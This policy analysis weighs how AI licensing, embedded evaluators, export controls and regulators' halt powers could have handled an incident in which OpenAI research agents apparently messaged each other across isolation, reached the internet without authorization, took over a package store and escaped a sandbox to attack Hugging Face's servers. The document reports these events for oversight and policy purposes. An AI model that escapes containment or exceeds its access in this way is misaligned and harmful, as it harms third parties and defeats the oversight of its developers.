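Suppose a license had required OpenAI to report any unauthorized internet access by its agents and any takeover of its test systems. New York's law sets a limit of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents, and California's usually allows 15 days. With those limits, the reports would have been due on these dates:

| What OpenAI staff found | 72-hour limit | 15-day limit |
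|---|---|---|
| About May 26: messages and internet access | May 29 | June 10 |
| June 27: alert traced to a test | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5: administrator control of the package store | July 8 | July 20 |

The break-in started on July 11. By then, a regulator would have had three reports under the shorter limit but only the first under the longer one. But neither state's definition of a reportable incident clearly covers the early signs, which had hurt nobody, and OpenAI's staff would also have had to recognize what they were seeing. A regulator might also have received the reports and not acted, much as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors recorded its liquidity problems and then waited.

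A condition on restarting could have had a more direct effect. OpenAI resumed testing two days after it discovered the takeover. A license could have barred it from resuming until an independent reviewer was satisfied with the repairs, which would at least have delayed the next tests. The reviewer might still have approved them, because nobody knew about the flaw through which the agents then escaped. But a reviewer who asked why supposedly isolated agents were writing to one another might have insisted on more than repairs to the package store.

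A duty to notify the agency of important changes might have helped before the tests began. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and was testing it with reduced safeguards. According to Wijk and colleagues, the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. An agency that knew this could have sent someone to try to break out of the sandbox first. The rule would need a short list of changes that count, such as removing safeguards or connecting agents to a new network. Otherwise, the agency would receive a notice for every software update.

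OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning and actions would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues did not check this claim because OpenAI's report was outside the scope of their work. OpenAI also expanded the system after learning what had gone wrong, and detecting a known attack is easier than detecting a new one.

### Evaluators inside the company

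In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on September 12, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Both companies later signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators.

Under Anthropic's first arrangement, announced on October 15, six METR staff received company computers, office space and much the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR staff can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction was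 unjustified. Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's program, announced on November 16, is more limited. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyze the models' internal calculations, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

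Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

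The limits on conversation matter because one OpenAI team had seen the warning signs in May, while the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand them in July. An evaluator who could talk to both might have made the connection. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

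Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station in the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank can't choose its examiners or negotiate what they may see, and the examiners work for an agency that can issue orders. Wijk and colleagues wrote that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that knowing this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal right of access would remove that worry.

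Inspectors would still have limited time. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Occasional visits can also miss the important period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from agents used inside OpenAI and three other companies, but its assessment period ended on March 16, eight weeks before the first message on the board.

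### From a warning to revocation

If the agency could only revoke licenses, it would rarely act, because shutting down a company with hundreds of millions of users would do great harm. The agency needs smaller sanctions that it can use while the facts are still uncertain.

The agency could start with a written finding and a deadline for correcting the problem. If the company missed the deadline, the agency could restrict the activity that caused the problem, for instance by forbidding tests with reduced safeguards until the sandbox passed an inspection. It could also fine the company, though it might have to sue to collect. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud. An AI law would be less vulnerable to legal challenge if it let the agency seek fines in court from the start.

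Suspending a model means stopping every copy of it. OpenAI had trouble doing this even when it was trying to stop its own research model. It reported all work with that family of models shut down by July 23, then found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. A license should therefore require the developer to keep an inventory of where each model is running and to practice shutting it down.

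A company's model weights still exist after it loses its license. When a bank fails, a receiver takes charge of its assets. An AI law would have to specify who keeps the weights, or whether the company must destroy them. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and removed the other copies. An agency could require the same of any developer whose license it revoked.

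Without a licensing system, governments have had to act after the fact. The Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California sued in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges the incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control".

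### What existing federal powers allow

The president already has some powers that resemble parts of a license. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum written before Trump's second term, ranks the Defense Production Act first. Congress passed the act during the Korean War to direct industry toward national defense. It lets the government demand information, and President Biden used it in an executive order to make developers report on their training runs, security and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

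The act also lets the president "allocate" materials and facilities. In theory, the government could reserve scarce chips for companies that met its safety conditions, which would come close to a license. The institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law, and no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Congress must renew the act's main powers every few years, so a licensing system built on them could expire.

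Export controls are a form of licensing, and the US government applied them to Anthropic's models in June 2026. They can cover software as well as chips, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But they generally don't apply to software that anyone can download. They also don't let the government decide whether an American company may train a model and use it within the United States.

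The institute also considers the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers and conditions on federal funding. The commission can punish a company for deceiving its customers about safety, but it may be unable to punish one that tells the truth about a dangerous model. Funding conditions apply only to companies that want the money. The memorandum's short answer is that existing law cannot support a full licensing regime.

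The major questions doctrine makes it risky to base AI licensing on existing law. The doctrine requires an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance to show that Congress clearly granted it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a general provision of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the country's electricity generation away from coal. A license to train AI models based on the word "allocate" in a 1950 law would invite the same objection. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress must pass a new statute. The statute should explicitly allow the agency to license training, internal use or deployment, and to suspend a license, so that courts don't have to infer these powers from broader language.

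Such a statute would also have to overcome political opposition. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any new AI legislation must survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Would a license restrict speech?

A developer could argue that a licensing law violates the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get official permission before they speak or publish. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

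Mark and Scher rely partly on a dispute from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export license. A federal trial court ruled that his source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but it didn't extend that reasoning to all software. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a final decision. Nobody reads model weights to learn what their author thinks, so Mark and Scher's distinction is reasonable, but it remains a prediction about what courts will do.

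Even if model weights were speech, a licensing requirement might be constitutional with the right procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and, if it wanted to block a film, to go to court and prove its case. If courts applied this test to AI models, an agency could not leave an application unanswered. A law that refuses permission by default when a deadline passes would need to give the developer quick access to a court.

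Licensing rules on training and internal use should be easier to defend in court, since a company that uses a model privately isn't publishing anything. Restrictions on research papers would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher write that the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

### Notice, reasons and the time it takes to write rules

The Constitution protects a license holder from losing the license without a fair procedure. Federal law also generally requires an agency to give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before it suspends or revokes a license. This statutory requirement does not apply when the violation is willful or when public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

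The hearing can sometimes come after the suspension. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that suspended the licenses of drivers who refused a breath test, because the drivers could get a hearing immediately afterward. An AI developer could also challenge a suspension in court. The judges would ask whether the agency had the legal power to act, considered the evidence and explained its decision.

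Mark and Scher see little constitutional danger in these requirements, but they advise Congress to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. A company that spends $1 billion on a licensed training run may think it has earned the right to sell the resulting model, so the law should make clear in advance that the run doesn't give it that right.

Writing the detailed rules may take longer than any single case. An agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the important ones and issue a final rule, which companies can then challenge in court. The Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Part 53 took effect seven years after Congress asked for it. Mark and Scher consider these delays the largest obstacle to approval regulation for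 AI.

Congress could avoid some of the delay by writing the first requirements into the statute and letting the agency issue temporary rules that take effect before the comment period ends. The agency could also add conditions to individual licenses, which would be quicker than changing a rule for everyone, though companies would complain if similar developers got different conditions.

### Who may order a halt

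Some regulators can stop an activity by their own order. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded many Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft in January 2024, the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, by contrast, has to sue in federal court to get an imminently dangerous product off the market at once. An AI law could follow either example.

The argument for an agency order is that it could be faster than a court order. In July 2026, agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers about 30 hours after an agent shared working Hugging Face credentials. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day, but government lawyers first have to prepare the case, and the judge has to understand it. An agency with inspectors inside the company would already know much of the background.

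The argument for requiring a judge's approval is that an agency might abuse the power to halt a model. A president could press it to halt the model of a company that had criticized him, or to help a competitor. The White House has already dismissed a nuclear commissioner whose term had years to run. A company could lose customers and investors before a court reversed the order, so even a private threat might make it obey. Judges are harder to pressure, since they can't be fired for a ruling. But requiring their approval wouldn't stop an agency from leaving a dangerous model alone because its owner has friends in government.

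The Hugging Face incident gives each side some support. OpenAI had warning signs for about six weeks before the final escape, enough time to go to court if anyone outside the company had known about them. Once the agents were attacking Hugging Face, even an agency order would probably have come too late, and OpenAI's own staff had the best chance of stopping them. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A license could require this without settling who else may order a halt.

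Congress could also give the agency an emergency power that expires quickly. Aviation has a similar safeguard. A pilot or airline that loses its certificate by emergency order can ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there was an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. The AI agency might be able to halt a named activity for seven days, with written reasons, after which the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. The agency could not issue the same order again without new facts. A company could still lose a week of business to a wrongful halt, and a hospital or bank that depended on the model would suffer too. That risk seems acceptable if the law limits the power to immediate threats of serious harm, because a justified halt that arrives a week late may be useless.

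## Effects on competition, open-weight models and foreign developers

Even a competent licensing agency could leave the public worse off. Licensing could protect large companies from new competitors, stop developers from releasing models for anyone to download, or hold back American developers while foreign ones carry on.

### Fixed costs and captured regulators

A license application costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose the testing, security work and legal advice cost $20 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, and 20 percent for one with $100 million. Waiting for a decision also hurts the smaller company more, because the larger one has earlier models to sell in the meantime.

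Established companies may also gain influence over the regulator, which economists call regulatory capture. This can happen without corruption. The agency needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it licenses, used to work for them, or hope to. The agency also learns what is feasible from those companies' applications. If it then writes its requirements around their methods, a newcomer with a different approach has more to prove.

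Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, makes a similar criticism in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. Broadcast licenses were originally meant to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but Wheeler says the industry got the government to weaken or drop those expectations. He proposes a new agency that would set and enforce standards for everyone who offers AI, without giving a few companies the "golden ticket" of a license.

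Radio licensing is a better guide to the risk of regulatory capture than to the risk of monopoly. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so the FCC has to turn some applicants away, whereas an AI agency could license every qualified applicant. But AI companies could lobby to weaken their license conditions, just as broadcasters did.

Supporters of licensing reply that a threshold can exempt small companies, and that companies above it already spend far more on training than they would on compliance. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI, a $20 million application would take a tolerable 2 percent of the budget, but one that cost $500 million, as NuScale's reactor certification did, would take half. The reply also doesn't address regulatory capture, which a threshold may make more likely, because an agency that licenses only five or ten companies depends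 heavily on each for information.

### What happened to new banks

Banking offers some evidence on whether licensing keeps newcomers out. In the United States, more than 130 new banks opened each year on average from 1976 to 2009, but only four opened in total from 2010 to 2015. Many people blamed the drop on the rules that followed the financial crisis. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) tested that explanation with a model of how many banks would open in each county each year, given the local economy, interest rates and the laws in force.

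Under 2006 conditions, their model predicts 136 new banks. With the economy and interest rates of 2013 but no effect from new regulation, it predicts 34. The weak economy and low rates would therefore have caused 75 percent of the decline. Low rates are especially hard on new banks, which have no older loans still earning higher rates. Existing banks also opened fewer branches in new areas, which rules aimed only at new banks can't explain.

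The effect of regulation is much less certain. Adams and Gramlich included a variable that switches on in 2010, the year Congress passed the main post-crisis banking law. Switching it on in the healthy economy of 2006 cuts the predicted number of new banks from 136 to 9, a fall of 94 percent. But the variable also captures anything else that changed around then, such as investors' fear of risk, so regulation could account for nearly all of that fall or none of it. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because the same founders may have had several reasons to stay away. If 25 percent of them would have opened a bank despite the economy, and 6 percent of those would have done so despite everything else as well, only about 2 of the 136 banks would have opened.

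Interest rates later rose, but few new banks opened. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) note in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* that only nine opened in 2023, even though the Federal Reserve's rate passed 5 percent that year. Using national data from 1960 to 2023, they found that technology mattered most. Online banking lets a large bank serve customers far from its branches, which leaves less room for a new local one.

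Jones and colleagues also estimated the effect of lighter regulation and lower capital requirements under 2023 conditions. Reducing both by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they had typically varied since 1960, would add 13 banks a year according to the body of the article, but only five or six according to its conclusion. The higher figure fits the article's other estimates better, but it is still far below the earlier 130 a year. The measures are also crude, because the article measures regulation by counting pages of federal rules for the whole economy, and technology by investment in computers and software, which has grown so steadily that it may stand in for other long-term changes.

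None of this shows that requiring a license keeps newcomers out, since founders also needed a charter in the decades when more than 130 banks opened each year. The terms of the license may matter more. In 2009 the FDIC began requiring new banks to keep to their business plans for seven years instead of three. An AI start-up would find it very hard to commit to one plan for that long.

### Models that nobody can recall

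A developer can take a dangerous model off its own website, but not off the computers of people who have already downloaded the weights. Suspending a license to release weights would therefore achieve little once the weights were public. Before granting the license, the agency would have to test the model with the kinds of changes a determined attacker might make, and allow for the better tools that attackers will have in a few years. It could ask the developer to offer the model through a website first, and to publish the weights only if several months passed without serious misuse. That would provide some evidence about the risks of release, although people using a website can't change the model as freely as people who have the weights.

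Enforcement would be difficult too. In the Brookings essay, Wheeler compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio and recalls a station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The FCC can track down a pirate station by its radio signal, but a model on a private computer doesn't broadcast one.

Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that restricting access to AI models would make society less safe. A general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm, so a regulator that insists on safety will let the public use only a restricted service while a few companies keep the full model. Their employees can retrain it, study how it works and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. People who want power will try to steal the weights, train their own model, or get jobs at the companies or the licensing board. Outside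 researchers who could help defend against attacks will have only the restricted version. Howard would instead regulate risky uses of AI and require people to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure.

Concentrated power is a serious worry, and a license that covered only public release would make it worse. A license that also covered internal use could limit what a company's own staff do with the full model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which makes it harder to accept Howard's claim that a model does nothing until someone uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. If he replied that testing is a kind of use, then regulating use would mean regulating what developers do in private. Open access also helps defenders most when they can respond as quickly as attackers. A software company may be able to fix a flaw within days of finding it, but vaccinating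 a country takes longer.

How much a release license could achieve depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, used an index combining many tests to estimate that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. If that applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the lag would be closer to eight months.

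### What a national license can reach

A government can require a license from any company that operates or sells in its territory. It can also bar cloud companies from hosting an unlicensed foreign model. This would affect Z.ai, which offers models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But the government can't stop a foreign company from training a model at home and publishing it, and would struggle to stop its own residents from downloading it.

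The United States has more influence abroad than most countries because frontier developers depend on American chip designs. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best of these chips could often rent time on them in another country, and it was unclear how far American law covered this. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to close the gap. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

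That amount equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those chips would need more than four years at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive, even if its operator had no part in the sale. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license. If a data center won't provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows the use is prohibited.

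The rule does not depend on whether a customer's models are safe, but a similar rule could deny chips to data centers that serve unlicensed developers, whatever their nationality. Congress would probably have to authorize it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for all of the November rule, since BIS had supported a bill to grant it such power, which Congress did not pass.

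American export policy is also inconsistent. In January, BIS (2026) began reviewing sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The November rule also removed a general export control on model weights, which the Biden administration had introduced but the government had never enforced.

### China's draft controls and the option of moving

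On October 16, 2026, China proposed controls on exports of 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that a company would need a license to export the weights or unpublished core technology of certain large models, including those that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the world's top ten on any of several measures. By October 20, four released Chinese models had reached the size threshold, but none had reached the compute threshold. Companies had to start registering such exports at once, before the rules were final.

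If Chinese regulators often refused these licenses, fewer powerful open-weight models would reach other countries, and an American licensing law would be harder to get around. The draft does not suggest that refusals will be common. The Straits Times reports that the draft excludes technology already in the public domain and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for open-source exports. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models over the internet, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. The controls would not stop a company from training or using a dangerous model inside China.

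American developers might respond to a training license by training their models abroad. They wouldn't have to move their staff, since engineers in California can run a job in a foreign data center. The law could prevent this by covering American companies wherever they train, and every model sold in the United States, including foreign ones. A company could still avoid the license by leaving the country, but it would lose the very large American market and would probably still need American chips.

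China's draft would make it even harder for companies to leave. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, moved to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities reviewed the sale, and the companies had to undo it. ChinaTalk says that under the draft, a similar sale would need an export license even after the company had moved.

### How long a refusal could hold back a capability

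Suppose an American agency refuses on January 1 to let a company release a model that can break into well-defended computer systems. If open-weight models are four months behind, a foreign developer would publish an equally capable one around May 1. Under Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for cyber capabilities, that would happen in July or at the start of August. The refusal would therefore delay public access to the capability by four to seven months. If the agency refused every such model, each new capability would still become public, but several months later.

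A delay of a few months can be valuable if people use it to prepare defenses. The developer could give software companies early access to the model, so they can fix the flaws it finds before attackers have a similar one. The delay would help much less against a new way to make a pathogen, because preparing a defense could take years.

The estimates also come from a period when American companies were releasing most of their best models. Foreign developers can train on the outputs of those models, so they might fall further behind if an American agency kept the most capable ones private. They might instead catch up and decide for themselves what to release. The estimates are also averages over many tests, so they don't show when someone will match a particular dangerous ability.

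A short lag is a much better argument against relying on a release license than against licensing training or internal use. If thieves can copy an American model's weights, there is no lag, so security conditions help preserve whatever lead exists. A license that made OpenAI secure its test systems could have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents, no matter how capable the models available from China were.

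## Permission rules already applied to AI models

No American statute requires a license to train or release an AI model. In June 2026, however, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and OpenAI delayed the general release of a model at the government's request. Since 2023, China has reviewed public chatbots before launch. The European Union and three American states impose duties on developers without making them wait for permission.

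### Executive Order 14409

In the spring of 2026, around the time Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because of its hacking abilities, the Trump administration was considering whether to vet such models in advance. An early draft of an executive order would have made vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026), and in May Trump rejected a version that asked for 90 days of access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that he said he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

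Under the order he signed on June 2, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". The decision depends on a classified test of cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and choose those partners together with the government. Nothing in this part of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also does not give anyone rights to enforce in court.

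Formally, this review is voluntary. The order names an official to decide which models are covered, but no one to decide whether a company may release a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks.

### The order to Anthropic

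On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5, a new model for the public, and Mythos 5, a more capable one. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone that night.

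The department had used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export, effective immediately. It had sent such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. With this letter, the government enforced export controls against access to an AI model for the first time (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and make a cyberweapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks also said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the tester found a narrow method that exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. CEPA,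 a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. If so, the review did not protect Anthropic afterward.

The legal basis is doubtful too. The rule that treats showing technology to a foreigner as an export is hard to apply here, because someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using Fable to using cloud computing, which the Commerce Department has treated as a service outside the export rules. The department would probably reply that a foreign rival could distill Fable from its answers. But the rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries,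 including Russia and China, but the letter itself covered foreign nationals from every country.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, so a challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

The department allowed limited use of Mythos 5 after about two weeks, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global reports.

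For those 18 days, Anthropic needed a license in the strict sense, because giving a foreigner access without one would have been illegal. But the government had published no standard that Anthropic could meet to get one.

### OpenAI's delayed release

On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners it had identified to the government. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence company RANE, reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to "become the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

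OpenAI would not have violated Executive Order 14409 by launching broadly on June 26. But it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models without warning, and it could reasonably fear the same treatment. The twelve-day wait looks like what a license would have produced, although nobody outside the government and OpenAI knows whether the company would have waited if it had felt free to refuse.

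### A secret framework and a public accord

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Officials showed it to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Those developers may eventually need to meet standards that their larger competitors have already read. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, and called the process "productive".

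On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have its board review the results. Trump called these standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord creates no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

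The accord now has a timetable. After officials met the companies on December 3, the White House said they had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each aims to have convened an independent board committee. The new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the same time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move away from the government scrutiny that Trump had ordered in June.

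### Why critics call this licensing

The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes the fullest case for the label in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, because the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. The center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could secretly use the same power to favor a political party or a company in which his family has invested.

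Critics on the other side of politics worry about similar abuses. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that the government's role in choosing early users could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk before the Mythos announcement, and Anthropic was suing to remove the label. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also objects to the use of export controls, because they depend on tracking physical goods. Both R Street and the Center for American Progress signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which accepts that parts of the framework may need to stay secret but asks for its standards, structure and operating details to be released.

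The administration says its review is voluntary. When the White House announced the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The Center for American Progress thinks the letter to Anthropic starkly contradicts the June order. The letter does contradict the order's message, but whether it contradicts the wording is less clear. The ban on reading a licensing requirement into the order applies only to the section on frontier models, and another section leaves the agencies' existing powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law without violating the order, as long as export law allowed what the department did.

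Of the six parts of a licensing regime, the federal system has a trigger that the public can't see and a way to withdraw permission. The government has not published what an applicant must show, who clears a release or what supervision follows. Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13 that the framework itself was still unpublished. It was unclear which models it covered, who could see the framework, and whether a participating company could still share its model with foreign governments. The government also had not described any way to appeal.

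The term "de facto licensing" fits the events of June and July better than it fits the reviews since then, because the public doesn't know whether OpenAI could have released Astra over an official's objection. The uncertainty is also a problem. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that unpredictable interruptions could push customers toward Chinese models, and calls for the kind of standing review body that the June order was written to avoid. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a process. Before the June 12 letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, with protection against political favoritism.

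### China's review of public services

China's rules come much closer to an ordinary deployment license. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to complete a security assessment and a filing if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice this includes most general chatbots. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the provincial office passes the application to the central office. The company is not supposed to launch the service until the regulator has accepted the filing, which makes the process stricter than the registration its name suggests.

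The standard is public and sets some numerical thresholds. Under the version issued in 2024, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90 percent of which must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a sample of legitimate ones. The 5 percent limit stops a company from passing with a service that refuses everything.

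Most of the risks in the standard concern content, including subversion of state power, discrimination and false information. A service could pass these tests and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they wouldn't have applied to a test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

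The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. It publishes a list of accepted services but no comparable list of refusals, so the totals don't show how demanding the review is. But they show that a government can process hundreds of applications if it has fairly fixed tests and provincial offices to do the first review. Companies that build an app on an accepted model generally need only a simpler local registration, which is similar to ControlAI's plan for application licenses. The regulator can order corrections or suspend a service. Companies can challenge its decisions through the general procedures for government decisions, but the generative AI rules provide no special appeal.

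### The EU's powers after release

The EU requires no approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Many developers have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Under the code, they should send the Commission a report on each new model, normally by the time they release it, but they needn't wait for an answer.

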